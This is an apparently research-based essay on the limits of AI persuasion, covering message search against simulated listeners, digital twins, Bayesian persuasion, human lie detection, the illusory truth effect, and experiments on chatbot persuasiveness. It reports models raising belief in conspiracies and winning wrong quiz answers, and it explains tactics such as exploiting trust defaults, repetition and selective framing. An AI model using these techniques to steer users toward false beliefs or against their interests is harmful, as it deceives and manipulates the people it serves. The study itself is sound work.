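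The theorem applies to human persuaders too, so it gives no reason to expect machines' persuasive ability to stop at the human level. If anything, the gap between how hard it is to find a persuasive argument and how hard it is to check one helps whoever has more computing power. In Wojtowicz's explanation, this gap is why people can be swayed even when all the facts are public, since adopting a case someone else has built takes much less work than building a rival one.

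The theorem also leaves out the main practical difficulty, which is checking whether a message works. Checking is easy only for a speaker who already knows exactly what the listener believes, and with real people it takes 40,000 participants.

### Practising on simulated listeners

A persuader could test messages on a program that responded as people do, instead of on real people. It could try a million messages overnight, then reset the simulated listener and try a million more. Whether this works depends on how closely the simulation matches real people.

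The standard measure of this is the correlation between predicted and real effects, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated. If both follow bell curves, a persuader who picks the message with the best prediction gets only that fraction of the advantage calculated earlier. With a standard deviation of one point, the expected gain over an average message is at most:

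| Messages searched | Perfect knowledge | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 points | 1.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 1 million | 5.3 points | 2.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 10^18 | 9.1 points | 4.6 points | 1.8 points |

A persuader with a poor simulator gains less from searching 10^18 messages than one with perfect knowledge gains from searching a thousand. Extra computing power helps little unless it also improves the simulator.

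Language models already predict the results of experiments well. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) reports that GPT-4's predictions for 476 effects from 70 survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Newer models do better still on a harder task. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models were trained. The median error of the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other studies.

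That is impressive, but choosing between messages requires more precision. For a yes/no outcome near 50%, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.7 percentage points, and the ads differed by much less than that. Some of the error is noise in the studies, and an error that applied equally to every message on a topic wouldn't change their ranking. Still, predicting which of two similar speeches will win more votes is harder than predicting which of two kinds of programme will work better.

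Simulated people can also resemble real people without responding to messages as real people do. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small, older models imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions did, but their errors in estimating how much the messages changed those answers were about twice as large. They did worst on actions. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's imitations. A persuader who trusted those imitations would focus on changing people's beliefs and get little action as a result.

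*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated listener meant to change its beliefs in a more human way. The listener has a small network of linked beliefs, in which, for example, "short videos reduce attention span" supports "social media are making people stupid". When the persuader speaks, a language model splits the message into separate claims. Each claim strengthens or weakens the beliefs it bears on, by an amount that depends on how relevant it is and on whether this listener responds to logic, emotion or authority. The language model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

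Another language model, acting as judge, rated these simulated listeners 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for language models just told to play the part. The judge saw only 50 conversations of each kind. On a stricter test, predicting the final beliefs of people who started with similar beliefs, the simulated listeners had an average error of 0.143, barely better than the 0.145 for models just told to play the part.

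The most useful finding is that plain simulators can badly mislead a persuader. Moore and colleagues included a deliberately stupid persuader that just repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", along with the proposition. In one conversation about internet censorship, it moved a plain simulated listener by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments moved the same listener by less than one point. Among six persuaders, including several leading models, the repeater ranked first with one kind of plain listener, second with the other, and last with the belief-tracing listener.

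A persuader trained on the plain listeners would learn to repeat itself, and real people would find the repetition tiresome. The harder a program searches, the more likely it is to find messages that exploit the simulator's mistakes, so the table probably overstates what a large search can achieve. A better simulator would fix this, and researchers are making progress on building one. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies that were not in its training data, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before the training.

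### What personal data adds

Steering one chosen person takes a simulation of that person, which researchers call a digital twin, and the results for these simulations are much weaker. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and opinions. They then asked both the people and their twins new questions, covering 164 outcomes in 19 studies.

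Twins built from more than two hours of questionnaires predicted people's answers little better than twins built from 14 basic facts such as age, income and party. The average correlation with people's real answers was 0.20 for the full twins and 0.15 for the basic ones. By another measure, how close each answer came to the real one, the full twins were no more accurate than the basic ones.

Later studies had similar results. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that digital twins can reproduce the average effect of an experiment but give little information about which people differ from that average. Newer models and richer data helped on some measures, but not reliably. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested models given a sample of a person's own writing. Their guesses about that person's personality often stayed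 close to the population average.

This is decent evidence that a file of personal data isn't yet enough to simulate someone's mind. It may be weaker evidence about what a persuader could learn in conversation. A questionnaire about spending habits may miss the one thing that would sway a man about his pension, whereas a chatbot can ask him. A persuader also doesn't need to predict everything about him, so personalised models can be more persuasive than impersonal ones even if they are poor at imitating people.

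### Learning from real conversations

Developers could skip the simulation and train a chatbot on results. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. The score could depend on whether the user changed their mind, bought the product or came back the next day. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* examines what such training can add.

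This avoids much of the work of testing messages one at a time. If 40,000 people each have a different conversation, an experimenter learns almost nothing about how well any particular sentence works. A program in training can still learn from all 40,000 that it does better when it asks about family before it mentions money. It can then use that lesson in conversations about subjects that never came up in training. Salespeople learn in much the same way, but each has only a few thousand customers to learn from.

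The method works best for habits that help with many people and show results quickly. It is much worse at learning to bring about one rare, drastic act, because a program that never succeeds gets no score to learn from. Lessons can also go out of date, as those from the political ads did between 2018 and 2020. The program learns whatever its makers measure, so a company that rewarded its chatbot for keeping people talking might end up with one that was good at winning trust, even if no one had meant to build a persuader.

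### Images that fool machines, and sometimes people

People who expect something close to hypnosis often point to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network go wrong. In the best-known case, from a 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, a network correctly labelled a photo as a panda, but labelled it as a gibbon with 99% confidence after changes too faint for a person to notice. If a brain is also a neural network, perhaps some odd-looking paragraph would make a person go wrong in a similar way.

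The attacker in that example had a copy of the network, so a computer could work out for every pixel whether making it lighter or darker would increase the error, and then adjust them all at once. Nobody has such a copy of a human brain. Words are also harder to adjust than pixels, because a writer can't make "pension" 1% more like "lottery", and a reader will notice if the text turns strange.

But attackers can sometimes succeed without a copy of their target. An image made to fool one network often fools others trained on the same task, and some of the effect carries over to people. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered images to fool a set of networks and showed people the images for less than a tenth of a second. The changes made people more likely to choose the wrong label. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of the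 same picture, each altered to make networks classify it as a different object, and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

That study found a small bias in forced choices between two nearly identical pictures, and nobody in it mistook a vase for a cat. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo got stronger results, also in 2023, using networks trained to withstand such attacks, which makes the networks respond to images more as people do. Fairly small changes designed on these networks often led people to put an image in the wrong category, including a category the researchers had chosen in advance.

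The analogy with altered images is partly right, because people share some weaknesses with machines, and an attacker finds more of them by practising on a machine that resembles people more closely. The nearest equivalent for language is the work of Tuckute and colleagues, who used a model to select sentences that raised or lowered brain activity in new participants. But recognising a cat takes a fraction of a second, and people have no stake in the answer. Someone making a decision about their pension can wait a day and ask a relative for advice. No experiment with altered images has come close to changing what someone values.

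### Does chaos in the brain make people unpredictable?

Prediction may also have a limit that no amount of data could remove. In a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow exponentially. If an error doubles every second, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends useful prediction by only ten seconds, because 2^10 is about a thousand. This is why detailed weather forecasts are of little use beyond about ten days.

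Single neurons and small groups of neurons can behave chaotically, but it isn't known how far the brain as a whole does. If tiny disturbances in the brain grow until they affect what people think and do, even a machine of unlimited intelligence couldn't predict exactly how someone would react to a speech next month. So it couldn't write a paragraph in advance and rely on its effect, or keep precise control of anyone for long.

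The usual reply is that a persuader needs to know only how people tend to respond, not exactly what they will do. We can be confident that sunglasses will sell in Madrid next July, even though nobody can forecast the weather there on a given day. Similarly, a good pinball player can't predict the ball's path after several bounces, but wins by keeping it within reach of the flippers. In conversation, a persuader can watch how the other person reacts to each remark and adjust the next one.

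This reply works only while the persuader stays in touch. A chaotic system drifts when left alone, and a person who closes the laptop goes back to friends, habits and second thoughts that push in other directions. People's tendencies can also change, sometimes for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Chaos is therefore a good reason to doubt that the same few words would work on everyone, or that one conversation could fix how a person behaves from then on, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that a chatbot could steer someone who talks to it every evening.

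## What stops people from being talked into anything?

A chatbot that talks to someone every evening has plenty of time and can learn a lot about them, but it still has to get past their judgement. We can see how much judgement could protect people by first considering a listener who reasons perfectly, then asking how far real people fall short.

### A prosecutor and a perfectly rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible, guilty or not. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report whatever he finds. The judge knows what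 he chose and why.

Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone, because a 30% chance of guilt is below the 50% she needs to convict. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts only the 30 guilty defendants. He can get more convictions with a deliberately inaccurate test that comes out positive for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the people who test positive are then guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty.

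The judge reasons correctly, but only the prosecutor benefits from the test. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about 70 defendants. With the test, she is still right about 70, because she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones.

### The most a persuader can achieve

The prosecutor cannot get more than 60 convictions, because a rational listener's beliefs after hearing the evidence must, on average, match her beliefs before it. If the judge expected an investigation to make her more confident of guilt on average, she would already have reason to be more confident. Cases that make her surer of guilt must therefore be offset by others that make her less sure.

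Let p be the listener's starting belief, t the belief at which they act, and q the share of cases in which they end up acting. In those cases their belief is at least t, and in the others it is at least zero, so their average belief is at least q × t. The average must equal p, so q × t ≤ p, and therefore

q ≤ p/t.

This holds when p is below t, because otherwise the listener would act without persuasion. For the judge, the ceiling is 0.3/0.5 = 60%. If she had initially thought guilt only 1% likely, the ceiling would have been 2%.

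How sure someone should be before acting on a claim depends on what is at stake. If they gain G by acting on a true claim and lose L by acting on a false one, they should act when their belief in the claim reaches L/(L + G). An investor who would lose seven pounds on a bad project and gain one on a good project needs to be at least 87.5% sure that the project is good.

| Starting belief | Listener acts at 50% | Listener acts at 90% | Listener acts at 99% |
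|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | 33% | 30% |

Suppose a rational man thinks that only 1% of strangers who offer to take over his pension would make him better off, and he won't sign unless he is 90% sure. He will accept at most 1.1% of the offers, however skilfully the strangers present them, and at least nine out of ten of those he accepts will be good. The limit depends on what he believes at the end of the conversation, so talking to him for longer doesn't raise it.

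### Why more bandwidth would not help

The prosecutor's best test has only two results, so it sends at most one bit, and the judge learns even less than that about whether the defendant is guilty. She starts with a 30% probability of guilt, which amounts to 0.88 bits of uncertainty. A negative result removes all of it, but a positive result raises the probability to 50%, which leaves her with one full bit. Positive results come up 60% of the time, so on average she learns 0.88 − 0.6 = 0.28 bits. That is enough to reach the ceiling on convictions, so the prosecutor would not gain any more by sending her further evidence.

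More messages can help when the listener has more than two options. A loan officer, for example, may need different grades to steer a bank's credit committee towards different loans. But the benefit shrinks quickly. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) proves that if a persuader already has k possible messages, adding one more increases their payoff by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). A 12th message therefore adds at most 20%, and a 102nd adds at most 2%.

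*Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) calculates how much a persuader loses when the channel is too narrow. In its example, a firm has many projects, each equally likely to be good or bad, and its investors approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. With unlimited communication, the firm can get 0.5/(7/8) = 4/7 of its projects approved, or 57%. Now suppose it can send only one yes-or-no message for every two projects. If the firm talks about half the projects and ignores the rest, it gets 29% approved. If it sends one message about each pair, it gets 33%. If it encodes information about a great many projects together, it can approach 52%. With this last method, the firm loses only about five percentage points, even though it has half the bandwidth it would need to describe every project fully.

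Errors in transmission can do more damage. If the firm can send only one message about one project, and it arrives wrong a quarter of the time, the investors can never be more than 75% sure, so they never approve anything. But if the firm can use the channel many times, it can repeat itself until the errors hardly matter. Le Treust and Tomala prove that once the channel can reliably carry as many bits as the listener is uncertain about, the persuader can get as close as it likes to the ordinary ceiling. At Bergey and DeDeo's rate, a 14-minute conversation carries about 11,000 bits, which would in principle cover 11,000 projects with one bit of uncertainty each.

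Bandwidth limits persuasion only when the channel is far narrower than language. For a single decision, a rational person's protection comes almost entirely from how they reason.

### What the ideal judge has that people lack

The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how many defendants are guilty, understands exactly how the prosecutor produced the evidence, and updates her beliefs without error. The prosecutor can't pay or threaten her, and nothing he says changes what she wants. Real persuaders often try to change what people want, and the ceiling doesn't apply when they do.

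The prosecutor also can't lie, but Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that being free to lie or hide evidence can never help a speaker against a rational listener, because the listener allows for it. Lying helps only against someone who doesn't allow for it enough. If the judge mistook the sloppy test for a perfect one, she would convict on every positive result, and the prosecutor could switch to a test that was positive for everybody. There may be no limit below 100% on how often a speaker can persuade a listener who misjudges where evidence comes from.

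*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) tested whether the AI model o3 could get a listener to make a particular choice. In the hardest version, o3 had to find out for itself what the listener knew and wanted. It did no better than chance against a bot that chose rationally, but when people replaced the bot, it did better than chance and no worse than human persuaders. People may simply be easier to persuade than the bot, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. The people also achieved the goals the game gave them better than the bot did, so if they were easier to persuade, it did not hurt them here.

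### How people check what they hear

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that people have a set of mental checks, called epistemic vigilance, that keep others from misleading them too often. People gain enormously from what others tell them, but a speaker often gains from deceiving them. If listeners had no defence, listening would eventually stop being worthwhile. Since people everywhere still talk and listen constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners must be fairly good at deciding what to believe.

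Some of the checks are about whether the speaker knows the truth and is willing to share it. Children start making both checks early. Three-year-olds prefer to learn from someone who has been right before and who seems kind, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will tell them something false. Adults judge speakers very quickly. When Willis and Todorov showed people photographs of faces for a tenth of a second, their ratings of trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This is evidence that people check quickly but not that they check well, because nobody can tell from a photograph whether someone is honest.

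People also check the message itself. To understand a sentence, they have to bring related beliefs to mind, and they notice if the sentence conflicts with those beliefs. If someone thinks Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells them he is only 22, they will realise something is wrong, because medical training takes years. They then have to either trust Lucy less or stop believing that Gil is a doctor, depending on which they were surer about.

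A speaker who meets this kind of resistance can offer an argument, which the listener can judge without trusting the speaker. Mercier and Sperber think human reasoning evolved to convince others and to evaluate the arguments others make. This would explain why people easily find arguments for their own side but are poor at finding the flaws in them.

A persuader can also exploit these checks. Only a few of a listener's beliefs come to mind at once, so a speaker can make a claim more likely to be accepted by bringing up the beliefs that support it. An estate agent might mention how much the buyer's sister made on her flat and leave out the crash ten years earlier. A listener can also see that a conclusion follows from a statistic without being able to tell whether the statistic is real, which may help explain why AI persuaders' inaccurate claims can persuade people too.

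### Do people doubt too much?

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of Sperber's co-authors, argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that humans are not gullible. He thinks our distant ancestors accepted very little from each other, and that people came to accept more kinds of message only as better checks made it safe. People often imagine the opposite, an arms race in which our ancestors began by believing everything and slowly learned to be suspicious. If Mercier is right, a tired or confused person should become more stubborn, and captors who try to brainwash prisoners by exhausting them should fail.

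Mercier also argues that people reject true messages more often than they accept false ones. The best evidence comes from experiments on advice. In a typical experiment, people estimate the date of a historical event, see a stranger's estimate, and then revise their own. Yaniv and Kleinberger found in 2000 that people gave their own estimate roughly 70% of the weight and the stranger's 30%. If the two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, the best policy is to average them, which halves the average squared error. A 70/30 split reduces it to 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 of the original. People in this position therefore get most of the benefit of advice, but they would do better if they trusted it more.

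Misplaced distrust is harder to notice than misplaced trust, because someone who turns away an honest builder may never learn that he was honest. Harkness (2020), reviewing Mercier's book, describes experiments by Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at telling whom to trust. One explanation is that people learn to judge trustworthiness by trusting others and sometimes being wrong.

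Mercier's *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) adds that these checks lead people to reject messages that clash with what they already believe. This protects them from strange new ideas, but much less from a persuader who builds on their existing beliefs. For example, a man who already thinks banks are robbing him won't find it implausible when a stranger says so and recommends somewhere else for his savings.

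The advice experiments are also limited evidence about persuasion, because the strangers had nothing to gain and the questions hardly mattered to anyone. And the average error doesn't show how much harm the worst one does. A woman who ignores nine good investment tips and falls for one fraud has mostly been too doubtful, but she has still lost her savings. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees with Mercier that responding to small cues, such as an appealing advertisement for one of two identical toothpastes, doesn't make people gullible. But it points out that this responsiveness gives manipulators an opportunity.

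Being hard to persuade is also different from being good at telling truth from falsehood. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately in seven AI models by having simulated users challenge the models' right and wrong answers. Instructing the models to change an answer only on evidence they could verify mainly changed how readily they gave way. It made only one of them better at distinguishing good challenges from bad. Similarly, evidence that people give too little weight to advice shows that they are reluctant to change their minds, but it doesn't show that they know when they should.

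### People are bad at spotting lies

The most direct evidence suggests that people are only slightly better than chance at telling truth from lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, without special equipment or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They believed 61% of the true statements but caught only 47% of the lies.

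People judged 47% of the lies to be lies, but also 39% of the true statements, so they were only 1.2 times as likely to suspect a liar as an honest speaker. If you think there is a 10% chance that someone is lying and then get the feeling that they are, that feeling should raise your estimate only to about 12%.

Timothy Levine's 2014 truth-default theory starts from results like these. Levine argues that people normally assume others are honest, without considering the alternative, until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a warning from a friend. He thinks this is sensible because most people rarely lie. When he and two colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults, 60% said they had told no lies in the past day, and about 5% of respondents told nearly half of all the lies reported.

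The arithmetic supports him when most of what people hear is true. If 90% of it is true, someone who believes everything will be right 90% of the time. Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly judge 61% of truths and 47% of lies, so someone who trusts their hunches would be right only about 60% of the time (0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%). But if half of what they hear is false, believing everything would make them right only half the time. A persuader who lies constantly can therefore exploit a habit of trust that makes sense with everyone else.

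Critics object that these experiments remove most of what people use to catch liars. Participants typically watch a short recording of a stranger and can't ask questions or check anything. Sperber and colleagues accept that people can hardly ever detect lies from behaviour, but think it is more important to study how people judge a speaker's knowledge and motives in a particular situation.

Levine's own research supports part of this objection. When he and his colleagues asked 202 students to recall a lie they had discovered, fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. Most had learned the truth later from other people, physical evidence or a confession. In one of his experiments, five expert interviewers questioned students who might have cheated on a quiz and judged about 98% of them correctly. So people can catch liars if they can ask good questions or check the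 facts, but they often find out only after acting on the lie.

Chris Street, a psychologist, disputes that trust is a default. Street argued in 2015 that people judge a speaker's honesty from the clues they have, and when they have no good clues they guess that the speaker is honest, because that guess is usually right. If Street is right, people who know that a speaker has reason to deceive them should be on their guard from the start, whereas if Levine is right, they may not think about deception until something goes wrong.

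### Does understanding something mean believing it?

Daniel Gilbert, a psychologist at Harvard, made the more radical claim that people automatically believe whatever they understand, and reject it only afterwards with extra effort. In an experiment published in 1990, Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about invented words presented as Hopi, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. Sometimes the experimenters distracted people just as that word appeared. People later remembered 55% of the false statements as false if they hadn't been distracted. When they had been, they remembered only 35% as false and misremembered many of the others as true. Distraction made little difference to their memory of true statements.

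A follow-up in 1993 used more serious material. People read reports of robberies in which false details appeared in red, and then recommended a prison sentence. The experimenters distracted some of the readers, who recommended about 11 years if the false details made the crime look worse and about 6 if they made it look milder. Undistracted readers recommended about 7 years in the first case and 6 in the second. The false details influenced the distracted readers even though everyone knew that red meant false.

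Sperber and colleagues reply that people in the Hopi experiment had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Learning that it is not a star tells them almost nothing, so they make no effort to remember it. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic belief disappeared. In 2009, Richter and colleagues found that people reject false statements quickly and without much effort when they know something about the subject.

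These replies work well against the claim that people believe everything they understand. They work less well against the robbery experiment, where the false details did matter. But the readers knew nothing else about the robbery, so they had nothing to check those details against. The results are consistent if distraction makes people more gullible mainly about subjects they know little about. In that case, Mercier's prediction that tired people become more stubborn may hold for politics or religion, where they have firm opinions, but not for the small print of a pension transfer.

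### Repetition

Another weakness is that people are more likely to believe a statement if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate plausible trivia statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time, and by the last session the students rated them about half a point truer on a seven-point scale, whether the statements were true or false. Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 such studies in 2010 and found an average effect of 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, depending on how they measured it.

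Knowing the truth doesn't always protect people from believing a false claim. Fazio and colleagues showed in 2015 that repetition made people more inclined to believe that the pleated skirt worn by Scots is called a sari, even when they knew it was called a kilt. A familiar sentence is easier to process, and people seem to take this ease as a sign of truth.

Repetition can make a statement more believable, but this effect has limits. In experiments by Brashier and colleagues (2020), asking people to judge a statement's accuracy when they first saw it protected them from the effect, provided they knew the facts. Pennycook and colleagues (2018) found that repetition didn't make people believe that the earth is a perfect square, though a later study with more statements this implausible found a small effect. Further repetitions also add less and less belief. When Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated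 statements up to 27 times, belief increased most the second time people saw them.

A persuader can therefore make a doubtful claim more acceptable by repeating it, but a shift of half a standard deviation on a trivia question is much less than getting someone to act against their interests. The philosophical paper *Belief* takes a position between Gilbert's and Mercier's. It describes people as remarkably gullible but still able to reject claims that are implausible or come from a dubious source.

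### Do these checks work on an AI speaker?

People learned to judge speakers by dealing with other people. Sperber (2013) argues in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that people tell the truth largely because others are watching for lies. A plumber who cheats one customer in a village may lose the rest. This deterrent works only if the speaker has a reputation and the listeners can tell each other what they know.

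An AI company has a reputation to protect, and a scandal over a lying chatbot could do the company serious harm. But a fraudster can run a chatbot under a hundred names and drop any name that people begin to distrust. Even a well-known chatbot talks with millions of people separately and in private, and none of them knows what it told the others.

Fluency is also a less reliable sign of knowledge than it used to be. A person usually has to learn something about a subject to give a clear, detailed answer with sources, but a language model can produce one in seconds, whether or not the content is right. Such answers can mislead models too. In experiments by Basta and colleagues, when a user cited a source that the model couldn't check, five of the seven models became more likely to give in, and four became worse at telling whether the user was right. People may react to citations in the same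 way, since few look up the sources.

The motives behind a chatbot's words can be harder to work out than a salesman's. Most people can guess that a salesman earns a commission, but a chatbot might be serving the user, the company that trained it, or a business that gave it instructions the user can't see. The same model can use the same friendly tone to help someone plan dinner and to try to sell them insurance.

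People have some defences against a persuasive chatbot. It has no face or nervous voice to show that it is lying, but Bond and DePaulo's results suggest that listeners lose little without these cues, because they learn little from faces and voices. People can still notice that a claim contradicts what they know, and they can take a day to check it, or ask a relative or a different chatbot.

### What happens when people know they are dealing with AI

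Labeling AI-written arguments may not protect readers from being persuaded by them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing. The arguments moved people's support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to how far people moved, even though nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

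Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in conversation. They had a chatbot argue with 955 people about conspiracy theories or other poorly supported beliefs they held. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI and others to a human expert. Confidence in the beliefs fell by similar amounts in both groups.

Labels do affect what people think of a text. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. Labelling a headline false had about three times as large an effect. Karinshak and colleagues (2023) found that people preferred vaccination messages without an AI label. Böhm and colleagues (2023) found that people rated an author as less competent when they thought it was an AI, but considered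 its advice just as good.

These results may be compatible if people use the label when they have little else to go on. A headline gives no reasons, so the reader has to rely on the source. An argument or a conversation contains reasons, and people who find them convincing may not care who supplied them. Ignoring the source is sensible if the reasons are true and complete, but it is a problem if they are invented or carefully selected, because then the reader should be thinking about who supplied them.

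Some people resist a chatbot's arguments because of what they think of the chatbot. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) discuss their analysis of transcripts from experiments by Thomas Costello and colleagues, in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories that people believed. Those most committed to a theory often resisted, some by treating the chatbot as a naive person. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another complained that it took anything written down as the truth.

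Wardle and colleagues argue that most experiments don't ask people beforehand what they think a chatbot is or whose interests it serves, and so miss the effect of these beliefs. One person may read an answer as expert advice and another as a company script. But the transcripts can't show whether distrust caused the resistance, because someone determined to keep a belief can always find something wrong with whoever challenges it.

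The complaint about naivety concerns the chatbot's competence. Neither that complaint nor a label that reads only "written by AI" addresses who set the chatbot up and what they wanted. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example could defend herself because she knew how the prosecutor had chosen his evidence and what he hoped to gain. To give readers the same protection, a label would have to include who instructed the chatbot and what they told it to achieve.

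## How far do AI systems move people in experiments?

In AI persuasion experiments, researchers write the chatbot's instructions, so they know its goal, but participants usually don't. Researchers then compare participants' opinions with those of a control group to measure how far a short conversation can move someone. The experiments can also hint at a limit to persuasion. If bigger models, special training and more knowledge of the listener all stopped increasing the effect, the most likely reason would be that listeners won't move any further.

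### From matching people to beating them

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person explained the theory and why they found it convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. Belief fell by about 20% on average, so someone who had been 80% sure would typically end up 64% sure. The effect was just as large two months later. Many psychologists had thought that people hold such beliefs to satisfy emotional needs, and that evidence would do little to change them.

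The chatbot in that experiment argued for the truth, but chatbots can also persuade people of false claims. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about it. GPT-4o raised belief about as much when it argued for the theory as it lowered belief when it argued against. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, though not at debunking them.

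Neither experiment compared the chatbot with a person. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that did, with 17,422 participants, and found almost no difference in persuasiveness. The difference, measured as Hedges' g (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's answers), was 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the AI's advantage would be half a point, and probably no more than about two.

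This result mostly describes old models used in ways that limited their persuasiveness. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Of the 12 comparisons, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single written message, so the AI couldn't respond to the reader. About three quarters of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies, so the average of 0.02 doesn't describe any of them very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2026 experiment in which newer models beat even expert persuaders.

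In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate a topic online against either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political party. GPT-4 with those facts had 81% higher odds than a human of increasing the other side's agreement. This means that when the two differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time, since 81% higher odds is a ratio of about 1.8 to 1, or 64 to 36. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people.

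In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid quiz participants more for correct answers while a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus, tried to talk them into a particular answer. When the persuader argued for the right answer, participants chose it 89% of the time with Claude and 85% with a human. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, they chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human. Some participants would have got the question wrong anyway, so 46% overstates how often Claude fooled people, but this doesn't affect the 11-point gap between Claude and the human persuaders.

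Claude's lead shrank as the quiz went on. Participants may have grown wary of it, which would suggest that epistemic vigilance works even within a single session. But a quiz shows people many arguments from one persuader in quick succession, while most scams only have to persuade someone once.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports by far the largest set of experiments, in which 19 language models talked with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that was trying to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. They had to complete only two exchanges to get paid, but on average they completed seven, which took nine minutes.

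The researchers varied several things at once and at random, which let them estimate what each one contributed.

| What the researchers changed | Gain in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 | 8.6 |
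| Picking the most promising of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
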